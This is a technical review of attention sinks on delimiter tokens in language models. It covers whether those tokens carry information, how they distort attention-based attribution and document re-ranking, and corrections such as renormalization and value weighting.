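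Guo and colleagues explain why such changes should work. In their account, softmax training pushes surplus attention toward tokens with short value vectors, and the added attention shortens those vectors further. This loop continues until almost every query gives the sink a high score. When they replaced softmax with ReLU in their toy model, the loop never started. The model learned the task within 200 steps, but its scores for BOS didn't rise and the BOS value vector didn't shrink. They also note that an older proposal, giving a model an extra token as a dedicated sink, doesn't end the phenomenon, because that token develops the same extreme properties.

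*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* cites reports of little or no sink in full-sized models that use gated attention or the Mamba architecture, which has no softmax attention. But the paper defines an attention sink as high attention to the *first* position. Guo and colleagues' ReLU experiment also measured attention only to BOS, and most of the evidence from Gu and colleagues' sigmoid-attention models concerns BOS too. These results don't establish whether periods and newlines become sinks in such models.

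The distinction matters because a sink can move. The GPT-2 paper warns that training may rebuild a sink from other components when a design blocks one way of forming it. If the new sink formed on a period, a test of only the first position would wrongly suggest that the design had removed the sink. A gate or a sink logit should make that unlikely, since it lets a head do nothing at any position. But the attention weights in a gated head still sum to one, and a delimiter could keep receiving a large share because the gate makes it harmless.

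## Are delimiter sinks empty, or do they carry information?

Gates and sink logits are based on the assumption that a sink's only useful function is to absorb surplus attention. This is plausible for a BOS token, which has no text before it, but a period follows a sentence and could carry information about it.

A token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to a head's output, so whether a delimiter sink carries information depends on the delimiter's value vector. If the vector is close to zero, the sink takes up attention but adds almost nothing to the output. If the vector is the same in every text, it acts as a constant bias. A constant vector that reaches only some of the later tokens could mark them as belonging together. If the vector varies with the sentence before the delimiter, it could serve as a summary of that sentence.

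### Replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues tested whether LLaMA2's massive activations need to vary with the text. They replaced each activation, at the layer where it first appears, with a fixed value, either zero or its average over 100 texts, and let the rest of the model run as normal. This changed four values in LLaMA2-7B, two on the first token and two on the first period or newline, but only two in LLaMA2-13B, both on the first token.

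| Massive activations | 7B: perplexity on WikiText | 7B: mean accuracy | 13B: perplexity on WikiText | 13B: mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The accuracy is a mean over five multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would score about 40%, so the models did no better than chance once the activations were set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not reduce accuracy. The large activations evidently have to be large but don't have to vary from text to text, which is why Sun and colleagues describe them as biases.

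We can't infer anything about the delimiter from the 7B model's collapse, because the intervention also covered the first token, and the 13B results show that losing the first token's activations is enough to destroy a model. Setting the values to their averages is more informative, because it should have done some damage if the exact size of the delimiter's activations carried information, and it did almost none.

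The intervention didn't change the other 4,094 values in the delimiter's hidden state. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, a typical one of these was 0.014 after normalization, while the largest value in the hidden state was 55. If all 4,094 were that size, they would make up about 1% of the normalized vector's length. They could make up more of the value vector if the value matrix mostly cancels the massive channels.

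Sun and colleagues also split the attention output for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." into the part from the two sinks ("Summer" and the first period) and the part from all other tokens. The sinks' part was nearly identical at every position. This is limited evidence that the sinks are empty, because all queries in a head share the same value vectors, so the sinks' part can differ between positions only if the attention weights do. A period that carried a detailed summary of its sentence would give the same result if every later token attended to it equally. The sinks' part was also very similar across different inputs, which is more relevant evidence against a summary, although this result also combines the period with the first token.

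In a further experiment, they trained GPT-2 models in which each head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belonged to no token:

$$o_i = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\,v' + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{i,j}}\,v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{i,j}}}$$

The sink logit described earlier is a simpler version of the explicit bias, with a constant score and no value vector. The models with explicit biases performed as well as standard ones and had no massive activations. However, GPT-2 has massive activations only on its first token, so this result supports the bias account for that token but doesn't test it for delimiters.

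Sun and colleagues suggest that models store a bias on delimiters such as periods because little is lost by overwriting a token with so little meaning. Doing so probably still hurts prediction somewhat, since LLaMA2-7B has to predict the word after the first period, and its input at that position is almost constant for most of the network. Comparing the model's error there with its error after later periods would show how large the effect is.

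### Short value vectors and dormant heads

Sink tokens usually have much shorter value vectors than other tokens, a pattern that Guo and colleagues call a "value-state drain". Suppose a sink receives 90% of a query's attention and has a value vector of length 0.1, while the other tokens share the remaining 10% and have value vectors of length 1. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.09, and the others together contribute one of length up to 0.10, even though the sink receives nine times as much attention.

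For delimiters, the best evidence comes from OLMo-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Guo and colleagues ran the summer-and-winter sentences through the model and examined layer 24. In the trained model, the first token and the period together received more than 90% of the attention, averaged over heads, and both had much shorter value vectors than the other tokens. These vectors shrank during training as the first token's raw attention scores rose.

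They then appended each of 128 random tokens to the prompt and recorded its raw attention scores. The scores on the first token and the period varied far less than those on other tokens. A period in this layer therefore gets about the same score whatever the later token is. If later tokens were retrieving something specific from the period, its score should vary more from token to token.

A head that puts nearly all its attention on such tokens adds very little to the residual stream, and Guo and colleagues call it dormant. They drew the idea from a one-layer toy model. When they removed the attention head's output, copying after a trigger token became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions didn't change. When they removed the feed-forward layer instead, the other predictions were ruined, but copying stayed much better than chance. The head therefore contributed to predictions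 only at the triggers, and elsewhere it attended to BOS.

The layer-16 head in Llama 2 7B seems to be an example of the same thing in a real model, since it matters for code but hardly at all for Wikipedia text. Removing its output also removed whatever its sinks contribute, so the model doesn't depend on that contribution for Wikipedia text. This is only one of the model's 1,024 heads, and the test doesn't separate the first token's contribution from the delimiter's.

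There is some tension between a sink that adds almost nothing and a bias that the model can't do without. The mathematics of the toy model shows how both can be true. Let $\alpha$ be the raw score on BOS and $\beta$ the BOS value vector, and let the other $n$ tokens have scores of 0 and value vectors that add up to $m$. The head's output is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + m}{e^{\alpha}+n}$$

Guo and colleagues prove that the loss is at its minimum when $\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}m$, where $c$ is any constant and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Substituting this makes $m$ disappear. What remains adds the same amount to the score of every possible next token, which has no effect on the prediction. The BOS value vector is therefore small but not arbitrary, because it cancels what leaks through from the other tokens. (The proof treats the mix of earlier tokens as fixed. In real text it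 changes, so a constant vector could cancel only the average leak.)

Sinks often have short value vectors, but not always. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only some sinks are "computationally active", meaning they have both high attention and a long value vector. The paper trains a classifier to detect false model output from sink scores. These scores are computed from attention alone, yet the classifier relies more on sinks with long value vectors. This pattern didn't hold in every layer, so it is safer to measure a delimiter's value vector in the head of interest than to assume it is short.

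### Catch, tag, release

If one sink is enough to absorb unneeded attention, there is no obvious reason for more to form later in the text. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that the later sinks have a different function, which they call "catch, tag, release". Tokens after the sink attend strongly to it (catch). The head then adds the sink's value vector to each of them, giving them a shared direction (tag). The tokens continue through the residual stream (release), where later layers can use that direction to identify them.

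The paper proves that a small model can solve a task this way. The input is a list of numbers with one separator at an unpredictable position, and the model must average the numbers after it. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. The second coordinate holds the tag. In the first attention layer, the raw attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, which is $x_i x_k + 1$ for two numbers and $s$ for a number and the separator. If $s$ is large enough, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it. The value matrix discards the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second.

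With $s = 100$ and the input 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, 7, the vectors change as follows:

| Token | At the start | After the first layer | Weight from the last token in the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 1/3 |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) | 1/3 |
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 99) | 1/3 |

The second layer gives a high score to tokens with a large tag and passes on only their first coordinate, so the output is the average of 2, 6 and 7, which is 5.

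In this construction, the separator passes on the same vector whatever numbers come before it, so it doesn't summarize them. The useful information is which tokens received the vector, and causal attention determines that. Replacing the separator's value vector with its average over many inputs would change nothing, although the model couldn't solve the task without that vector. The LLaMA2-7B result, where fixed values worked as well as the real ones, is therefore compatible with this kind of tagging.

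The evidence from a real model is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found two sinks in a layer 3 head of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, each of which drew attention from a group of later tokens. Principal component analysis of the head's output separated the tokens according to the sink they attended to. The residual stream at layer 17 showed a similar grouping.

The grouping within the head is almost automatic, since two tokens that give most of their attention to the same sink must receive similar outputs. The grouping at layer 17 is more interesting, but the tokens that attend to the second sink also come later in the text and sit near one another, and either could make their vectors similar. Showing that the model uses the tag would require an intervention, such as deleting the shared direction before layer 17 and checking what the model can no longer do.

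The paper includes a coarse intervention, comparing three methods that compress Phi-3 Medium by 50%. One of them, OATS, approximates each weight matrix as a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one (a matrix built from a few directions). Removing the low-rank part from one layer's query, key and value matrices also removed the sinks in the head the researchers examined. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, have no low-rank part, and both lost a sink that OATS kept in a head of layer 36.

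All three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model pulled ahead, and the SparseGPT model didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues infer that sinks help a model keep the examples apart. That is plausible, but compressing a model by half changes much more than its sinks, so the gap could have other causes.

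The later NeurIPS version, *Attention Sinks*, adds a small problem on which the mechanism emerges through training instead of by construction. It also makes a stronger claim about content, reporting that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) could read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true. For a tag to reveal that, either the sink's value vector or the attention to it must vary with the statement. The sink would be something like a summary only if its value vector varied. Probes can also detect information that the model doesn't use.

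### Keeping the separators and dropping the rest

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tests how useful separators are by letting each token attend to only three groups of earlier tokens: the first few, the nearest $n$, and every separator. The separators are nine punctuation and whitespace characters. The model saves memory by storing keys and values only for these three groups.

The most relevant experiments use an ordinary model without retraining, so they show what information separators already hold. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU with five. In every row except the first, the model also keeps three initial tokens.

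| Tokens kept | GSM8K accuracy | Cache used | MMLU accuracy | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.3% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| Nearest 256 and all separators | 77.2% | 47% | 64.7% | 45% |
| Nearest 256 and every fourth token | 72.3% | 49% | 62.9% | 53% |
| Nearest 256 and every fifth token | 70.4% | 46% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Nearest 380 | 71.4% | 48% | 63.4% | 53% |
| Nearest 256 | 68.6% | 26% | 62.1% | 38% |

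(These use the stricter of the paper's two ways of scoring GSM8K. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the last row.)

The setups that keep every fourth or fifth token are the most useful control. They use about as much memory as SepLLM but score 5 to 7 points lower on GSM8K. Every setup keeps the initial tokens, so those can't explain the difference. The separators' keys and values are therefore more useful to this model than those of arbitrarily chosen tokens. Keeping four kinds of separator instead of nine barely lowered accuracy (76.9%), but keeping only two reduced it to 70.4%.

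Chen and colleagues conclude that each separator compresses the segment before it. The results are consistent with that, but also with separators conveying little more than the layout of the prompt's worked examples. A GSM8K problem and its solution usually fit within the nearest 256 tokens, so the separators mostly preserve information about the eight worked examples. The model may need little from these beyond layout details such as how long the steps are and where the answer goes, and commas and newlines could supply much of that. A better test of compression would repeat the comparison with a prompt that states a fact once, far outside the window.

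The SepLLM paper tests whether the model can retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. SepLLM succeeds in most cases, and Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the separators hold the sentence's content after its other tokens are gone. But in the Llama-3 version, the first two and last two layers kept full attention, so the model could still attend directly to the hidden sentence in those layers. A smaller model trained with the method also kept full attention in its first and last layers. The comparison method, which keeps only initial and recent tokens, had no full-attention layers.

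On very long books there was no such exception, and the benefit was modest. With the same maximum cache of 324 tokens, reserving space for 64 separators reduced perplexity at 4 million tokens from 36.1 to 33.9.

The experiments with retraining answer a different question. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, from scratch with the restricted attention pattern. One of their tests, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage:

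| Tokens kept during training and testing | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Cache used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.8 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Initial and nearest 64 | 44.0 | 26.7% | 15% |
| Initial, nearest 64 and separators | 40.1 | 29.0% | 25% |
| Initial, nearest 128 and separators | 30.2 | 33.2% | 32% |

They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for a few hundred steps. GSM8K scores rose from 54.4% to 56.0% for the base version and from 77.3% to 77.6% for the instruction-tuned version, with less than half the cache. The 77.3% is the original model's score, so the baseline seems not to have had the extra training, and the small gains may come from that training.

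Separators can evidently learn to carry information when a model is trained with few other ways to pass it along. This makes SepLLM a reasonable design for saving memory, but it isn't evidence that periods carry information in an ordinary model.

### How much do the findings conflict?

The two sides probably disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly studied different tokens. SepLLM's results without retraining come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With ordinary input, base Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, seem to have strong sinks only on the first token. The SepLLM paper does show separators receiving a lot of attention in Llama-3, but its full-size attention maps cover only one mathematics problem, in one head of each of the first three layers, which is before or around the point where strong sinks usually form. The separators that preserved so much accuracy may therefore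 not have been sinks in the strict sense. The first period in LLaMA2-7B's input is a sink in that sense, and the evidence favors the view that it acts as a constant rather than carrying information.

A token can also receive a lot of attention without summarizing the preceding sentence, because the attention it receives depends on its key, while what it gathers from that sentence depends on its query. Chen and colleagues conflate the two when they argue that separators must take in more from other tokens because they have high attention scores with them.

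For strong early sinks, acting as a sink and carrying information may work against each other. If a delimiter becomes a sink by attending mostly to itself, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose, it has gathered little information from its sentence by the time the massive activations appear. Normalization then shrinks the rest of its representation to almost nothing. Periods that never became strong sinks have neither limitation, so they are the best placed to summarize their sentences.

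The same token can also pass on different information at different depths. A late-forming sink like those Wong and colleagues found could pass on details of the text in early layers and a nearly constant vector in later ones. Heads also differ because each has its own value matrix, so a vector that one head shrinks to almost nothing may keep its full length in another.

Tagging is harder to reconcile with the results from LLaMA2-7B. In that model, the first token and the first period are almost identical after normalization, so their value vectors should be almost identical too. A token would then receive almost the same information from either sink, and nothing would mark its segment. In Phi-3 Medium, the two sinks produced different groups, so their value vectors must differ in that head.

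Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias account describes the first token and that tagging describes later sinks. LLaMA2-7B's period doesn't fit this division, because it comes later but behaves like the first token. For LLaMA2-7B and Phi-3 Medium, it would work better to divide sinks by whether they have massive activations. In the one-sentence test by Oh and colleagues, Phi-3 had massive activations only on the first token, so Phi-3 Medium's second sink may have formed without them. This is a guess from two models, and nobody seems to have checked the second sink directly.

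### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The missing experiment would change only the delimiter's value vector. It would leave the key alone, so that all attention weights in that layer stay the same, and it would leave the first token alone, which the LLaMA2 intervention did not. The accounts predict different results:

| Replace the delimiter's value vector with | Resting place | Constant bias | Segment mark | Summary |
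|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | No effect | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Its average over many texts | No effect | No effect | No effect | Harm |
| The first token's value vector | No effect | No effect if both tokens hold the same bias | Harm | Harm |

A tag that reveals whether a statement is true would count as a summary if the information is in the value vector, and as a mark if it is in the attention weights. Running the test separately for each layer and head would show whether the answer changes with depth. Making the same replacement on periods that aren't sinks would provide a control. LLaMA2-7B, Phi-3 Medium and Llama-3-8B are the obvious models to start with. Average loss might hide a small effect, so the test should include questions about the sentence before the delimiter.

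Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on vision transformers, some of which have register tokens, extra learned tokens that other researchers thought might collect information about the whole image. They replaced every register's entire hidden state, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models of different sizes, so the registers were acting as biases. In text, replacing a period's entire hidden state would also wipe out the model's prediction of the next word, so the value vector is the better target.

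Replacing a period's value vectors with those from the end of a different sentence would be a sharper test than replacing them with an average. If the vectors hold a summary of their sentence, the model should start answering questions based on the wrong sentence.

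## How should attention over a long prompt be read when delimiters are sinks?

People often use attention weights to judge which parts of a long prompt influenced a model's answer. Search tools can rank documents by the attention they receive from a question, and researchers look for important sentences in attention heatmaps. A delimiter sink can distort both the rankings and the heatmaps, because most of the attention it receives may have little to do with the text around it.

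An invented example shows how much one newline can matter. A prompt contains documents A, B and C, followed by a question. In one head, a query token in the question gives a weight of 0.60 to BOS and 0.20 to the newline that ends document A's title. The texts of A, B and C receive 0.04, 0.11 and 0.05. The table shows each document's share under three ways of reading these weights.

| Reading | A | B | C |
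|---|---|---|---|
| Drop BOS, count the newline as part of A | 60% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Drop BOS and the newline | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Drop BOS, multiply each weight by the length of the value vector | 24% | 52% | 24% |

In the last row, the newline's value vector has an assumed length of 0.05, and every other token's has a length of 1. Dropping only BOS makes A look like the main source, but five sixths of A's score comes from the newline. B ranks first in the other two readings.

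### Stripes in heatmaps

A sink appears as a vertical stripe in a heatmap with one row per query and one column per key. An important sentence can also produce a stripe, and according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, sinks that look alike can come from different computations.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses stripes in attention maps to find influential sentences in the reasoning that models write before an answer. It measures how much attention each sentence receives from later text, and calls heads that concentrate on a few sentences "receiver heads". These heads usually attend most to the same sentences, and disabling them reduces accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

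That ablation is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't show which token in a sentence they attend to. One of the models is DeepSeek-14B, in which Wong and colleagues found late-forming sinks on spaces and digits from layer 22 onward. *Thought Anchors* plots the heads of layer 36, where such sinks can still be active. If many heads shared the same sinks, they would also attend to the same sentences. Listing the most attended token in each sentence would show whether sinks explain any of the stripes.

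Longer prompts can make stripes stand out more. Suppose the prompt in the example had ten times as much text. If every raw attention score stays the same, all the original weights fall by a factor of 2.8, and the newline still receives 1.8 times as much attention as B's text. But if the two sinks still receive 80% of the attention, the weight on B's text falls to 0.011, and the newline receives 18 times as much. Real models probably fall between these cases.

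A long prompt has more tokens than an attention plot has pixels along each side, so the weights must be combined into blocks. Averaging each 10-by-10 block makes a one-token stripe ten times fainter. Taking the maximum of each block keeps the stripe at full strength but makes it look ten tokens wide.

### Passages that contain a sink

Most passage scores add up the attention that a passage receives from the question. For a question with tokens $Q$ and a document $d$, the score in one head is

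$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in d} A_{i,j}$$

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) uses this score to find the heads best at retrieval. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su, 2024) sums it over all heads and layers to re-rank a search engine's results. A newline or period inside the document counts as much as any word.

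Chen and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A" to see what receives attention when no document is relevant. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, titles, named entities and punctuation received the most. Documents at the beginning and end of the prompt also received more attention. *SAGE* (2026), a method for selecting relevant parts of long documents, reports a similar problem with structural words. The heading "Introduction" scores highly without a correction called differential attention.

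Adding more documents doesn't remove this error. In the example, A's lead over B stays at about 2 to 1 if raw scores are constant, and grows to almost 19 to 1 if the sinks keep their share. Relevant passages can also lower each other's attention weights. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) prove in *AttnTrace* an upper limit on the largest attention weight among a group of important tokens. If $m$ such tokens have identical keys, none can receive more than $1/m$. In their experiments, the largest weight on a malicious passage's tokens fell as they added more passages with the same aim while keeping the total length fixed.

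Splitting a long document into chunks changes the error again. *SAGE* runs each chunk through the model separately and then corrects the attention weights for chunk length, because attention in a short chunk is divided among fewer tokens. If the correction multiplies each weight by the number of tokens in the chunk, a token with an average weight scores 1 in any chunk. A sink that always receives 20% of the attention would score 20 in a 100-token chunk and 200 in a 1,000-token chunk.

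Scores based on the single most attended token are especially vulnerable to delimiter sinks. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to keep useful notes on long texts, computes two attention scores for a stretch of context. The first is the total attention the stretch receives from the tokens of the correct answer. The second takes each answer token's highest attention to any token in the stretch, then averages these values. If the stretch contains a strong newline sink, the second score may mostly measure attention to that newline.

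### Averages over layers and heads

A delimiter can be a sink in some layers and an ordinary token in others. Suppose a late-forming sink receives a weight of 0.02 in 22 of a model's 48 layers and an even share in the rest. Its average weight over all layers is about 10 times an even share in a 1,000-token prompt, and about 92 times in a 10,000-token prompt if the sink keeps the same weight. The average hides that the token was ordinary in more than half of the layers, and the 22 sink layers dominate the average more as the prompt grows. Longer texts can also contain more late-forming sinks.

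Heads differ in the same way. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) measures attention to the document that contains the answer as the prompt grows from 500 to 10,000 documents. At layer 19, this document's share of the attention output collapses. The paper bases its head statistics on six retrieval heads and leaves out six others that act as sinks. With $N$ documents, each sink head gives the answer document $1/N$ of its attention, which is close to zero at every size. Averaging all twelve heads would make the drop look about half as large.

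Some models also have layers that attend only to nearby tokens rather than the whole prompt. Gemma 3 alternates between these local layers and global ones. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) therefore used only its global layers to score documents.

### Chat-template tokens

Chat templates wrap a prompt in special tokens that mark the speaker and the start of each turn. In DeepSeek-14B, the two template tokens after BOS are early sinks. If an analysis drops only BOS and treats everything else as the user's text, it counts attention to those two tokens as attention to content.

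Misreading the attention on a prompt template's delimiters is the easiest error to avoid, because the template determines where they are. In a single-turn prompt, the number of these delimiters doesn't change with the length of the document, but their attention weights can stand out more in a longer document as the weights on ordinary tokens shrink. In a conversation, each turn adds more delimiters, and an analyst has to check whether the later ones also become sinks.

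### Find the sinks in each layer

The first step is to compute sink scores separately for each layer and head and compare them with the hidden states at the same layer. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the norm of the first token's hidden state jumps at the same layer where its sink appears. Averaging the hidden states over all layers would blur that jump.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a simple activation test that Kang and co-authors used on models that take both images and text. It compares a token's values in a few known sink channels with the root mean square of its whole hidden state:

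$$\phi(x) = \max_{c\in C}\frac{|x_c|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ exceeds 20. For models built on LLaMA-2-7B, $C$ contains channels 1415 and 2533; other models need their own list. With 4,096 channels, the highest possible $\phi$ is 64, and the two LLaMA2-7B tokens in the earlier normalization example both reach about 55.

Recording both the attention and activation tests is useful because they can disagree. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that some image tokens have very large activations in the image encoder but receive little attention in the language model. A period can also receive extra attention without having massive activations. It may then be a milder sink, or it may carry useful information.

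The attention test uses more memory than the activation test, which needs only the hidden states from one ordinary run. For a 10,000-token prompt and a model with 1,024 heads, the full set of attention weights has about 51 billion entries, or 100 gigabytes at two bytes each. Keeping only the weights from a 50-token question reduces this to about 1 gigabyte, but a full sink score also needs queries from the rest of the prompt. Sampling some of those queries is a reasonable compromise.

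### Renormalize, and report what was removed

The next step sets the sinks' weights to zero and rescales the others. If $m_j$ is 0 for a sink and 1 for any other token, the new weights are

$$A^*_{i,j} = \frac{m_j A_{i,j}}{\sum_k m_k A_{i,k}}$$

This takes almost no extra work once the weights are available. It preserves the ratios between the remaining tokens but hides how little attention they received. In the opening example, B's 55% is only 11% of the head's total attention, so an analysis should also report that the sinks absorbed 80%.

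Whether heads are combined before or after renormalizing also affects the result. Suppose one head gives 99% of its attention to sinks, 0.7% to A and 0.3% to B, while another gives 10% to sinks, 18% to A and 72% to B. Renormalizing each head and then averaging gives A 45% and B 55%. Adding the raw weights and then renormalizing gives A 21% and B 79%. The first method counts the 1% of non-sink attention in the first head as heavily as the 90% in the second. Longer prompts could make this worse, because they leave each ordinary token in a sink head with even less attention.

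Mutisya and Mugane measured the effect of such filtering in the translation model NLLB-200. They removed special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then renormalized the remaining attention at every step, layer and head before averaging. Their similarity score rose from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model received the correct translation so far, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it continued from its own output.

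They conclude that raw attention understates content-level similarity by nearly half. However, the score measures how evenly attention is spread, so removing one very large weight should raise it. The gap between the two conditions also grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, but it hardly changed as a share of the higher score (22% before and 24% after). Most of the apparent gain is therefore a change of scale. The results don't show that the filtered weights identify the right source words more often.

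### Weight attention by value vectors

Removing sinks requires a yes-or-no decision about each token. Weighting by value vectors avoids this, because a token with a high attention weight and a short value vector automatically counts for little. The method goes back to Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, who measured the length of what each token adds to a head's output:

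$$\text{contribution}_{i,j} = \big\|A_{i,j}\,f(x_j)\big\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the token's input to the attention block, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce its value vector, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Including $W_O$ matters because it can lengthen some value vectors and shorten others.

In BERT, separators, periods and commas had large attention weights but generally small contributions. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for other words. Short vectors offset high attention much more consistently for separators than for punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare words, so weighting attention by vector length lowers the scores of common words in general.

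A vector's length doesn't reveal whether it adds to the head's output or cancels another vector. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore includes direction as well. If $o_i$ is the head's output and $\theta_{i,j}$ is the angle between $o_i$ and a token's value vector $v_j$, the idea can be written as

$$c_{i,j} = A_{i,j}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cos\theta_{i,j}$$

These contributions add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have value vectors of length 1 and receive attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two vectors point in opposite directions, and the third is at right angles to them. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives the tokens 40%, 40% and 20% of the credit. But the first two cancel, so the whole output comes from the third, and its $c$ is 1. *Contribution Weights* reports that the direction of a token's value vector affects its influence more than the vector's length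 does.

Value weighting needs no extra run of the model. For 10,000 tokens and 1,024 heads, it requires computing about 10 million vector lengths. Taking direction into account also requires each head's output for each query. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found that the keys and values of sinks were short but still structured, and warned that a small length doesn't make a token irrelevant.

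### Subtract a neutral query

Chen and colleagues also use their "N/A" query to correct attention scores. They run the prompt once with the real question and once with "N/A", then subtract the second set of scores from the first. A sink attracts attention from almost any query, so the subtraction cancels most of its score without anyone having to identify the sink.

The cancellation isn't exact. A query that matches nothing in the prompt leaves more surplus attention, so sinks may receive more from it than from the real question. In the opening example, suppose "N/A" gives BOS 0.66, the newline 0.28 and each document's text 0.02. The corrected scores are then 0.02, 0.09 and 0.03 for the texts of A, B and C, but −0.08 for the newline, which makes A's total −0.06. The method reduces this problem by discarding tokens whose corrected scores are more than two standard deviations below the document's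 mean.

In the original tests with Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the subtraction lowered ranking quality (nDCG@10, here scaled from 0 to 100) from 76.1 to 71.3 on a set of scientific claims and from 38.1 to 28.8 on financial questions. The second run adds only about 30% to the computing time because it can reuse the documents' stored keys and values.

Karypis and colleagues tested the same correction on Llama-3.1-8B and two other models by presenting the documents in five different orders. On the scientific claims, the rank correlation between scores in the original order and scores in the shuffled orders rose from 0.25–0.29 to 0.43–0.49, so the scores still depended heavily on document order. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to delimiters, because the subtraction also removes preferences for positions, titles and names.

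The correction can also remove real information. When a task has detailed instructions, Karypis and colleagues place them next to the question, because instructions before the documents have little influence on the ranking. The neutral run then still contains the instructions, so its attention may already favor relevant documents. The table gives ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1 for two benchmarks. InstructIR attaches a long, individual description of the user to each question, while ExcluIR uses one short instruction for all questions.

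| Benchmark and model | No subtraction | Neutral run with instructions | Neutral run without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructIR, Gemma-3-4B | 0.578 | 0.275 | 0.825 |
| InstructIR, Qwen3-4B | 0.422 | 0.103 | 0.494 |
| InstructIR, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.677 | 0.228 | 0.810 |
| ExcluIR, Gemma-3-4B | 0.725 | 0.816 | 0.784 |
| ExcluIR, Qwen3-4B | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.293 |
| ExcluIR, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.509 |

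Correcting with the wrong baseline can do more harm than not correcting at all. On InstructIR, keeping the instructions in the neutral run removes much of the useful signal. On ExcluIR, leaving them out ruins the ranking in two of the three models. Karypis and colleagues propose mixing the two neutral runs in a proportion chosen on a small validation set, which requires a third run for each prompt.

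### When delimiters carry the signal

Deleting every period and newline from an attention analysis can discard useful evidence. Wang and colleagues try to find the passages that caused an output, such as malicious instructions hidden in a long prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they saw attention within a passage concentrate on a few tokens, including periods, and suspect these tokens collect information about the sentence.

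Their method therefore favors sinks rather than removing them, by averaging only the five most attended tokens in each passage. In one test with 100-word passages, this raised precision by 10% and recall by 7% compared with averaging all the tokens. The test varied the number of tokens averaged, not their type, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delimiters. But it suggests that removing all delimiters could discard some of the best evidence.

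This doesn't contradict the newline example. Llama 3.1 seems to lack strong delimiter sinks, so its periods may still carry information. It is therefore safer to remove a delimiter only in layers where it meets the criteria for a sink and contributes little after value weighting. If the newline in the example had a value vector of length 1, value weighting would leave A at 60%. Reporting the ranking with and without delimiters shows how much removing them changes it.

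### Move the delimiter

These corrections all use a single version of the prompt. A more direct test is to change the delimiter and see what happens to the stripe. In the example, the newline could move from the end of A's title to the end of B's. If its 0.20 of attention moves with it, A's share of non-BOS attention falls from 60% to 10% and B's rises from 27.5% to 77.5%. If A keeps most of its share, something else in A attracts the attention.

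Replacing the newline with a space tests whether the stripe depends on that token. Putting a newline after every title tests whether the newline's order in the prompt matters. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first period or newline in the text should become a sink, so the later titles shouldn't gain stripes. Each variant takes one more run. The edits should change as little else as possible, because moving a token also shifts the positions of the text between its old and new places.

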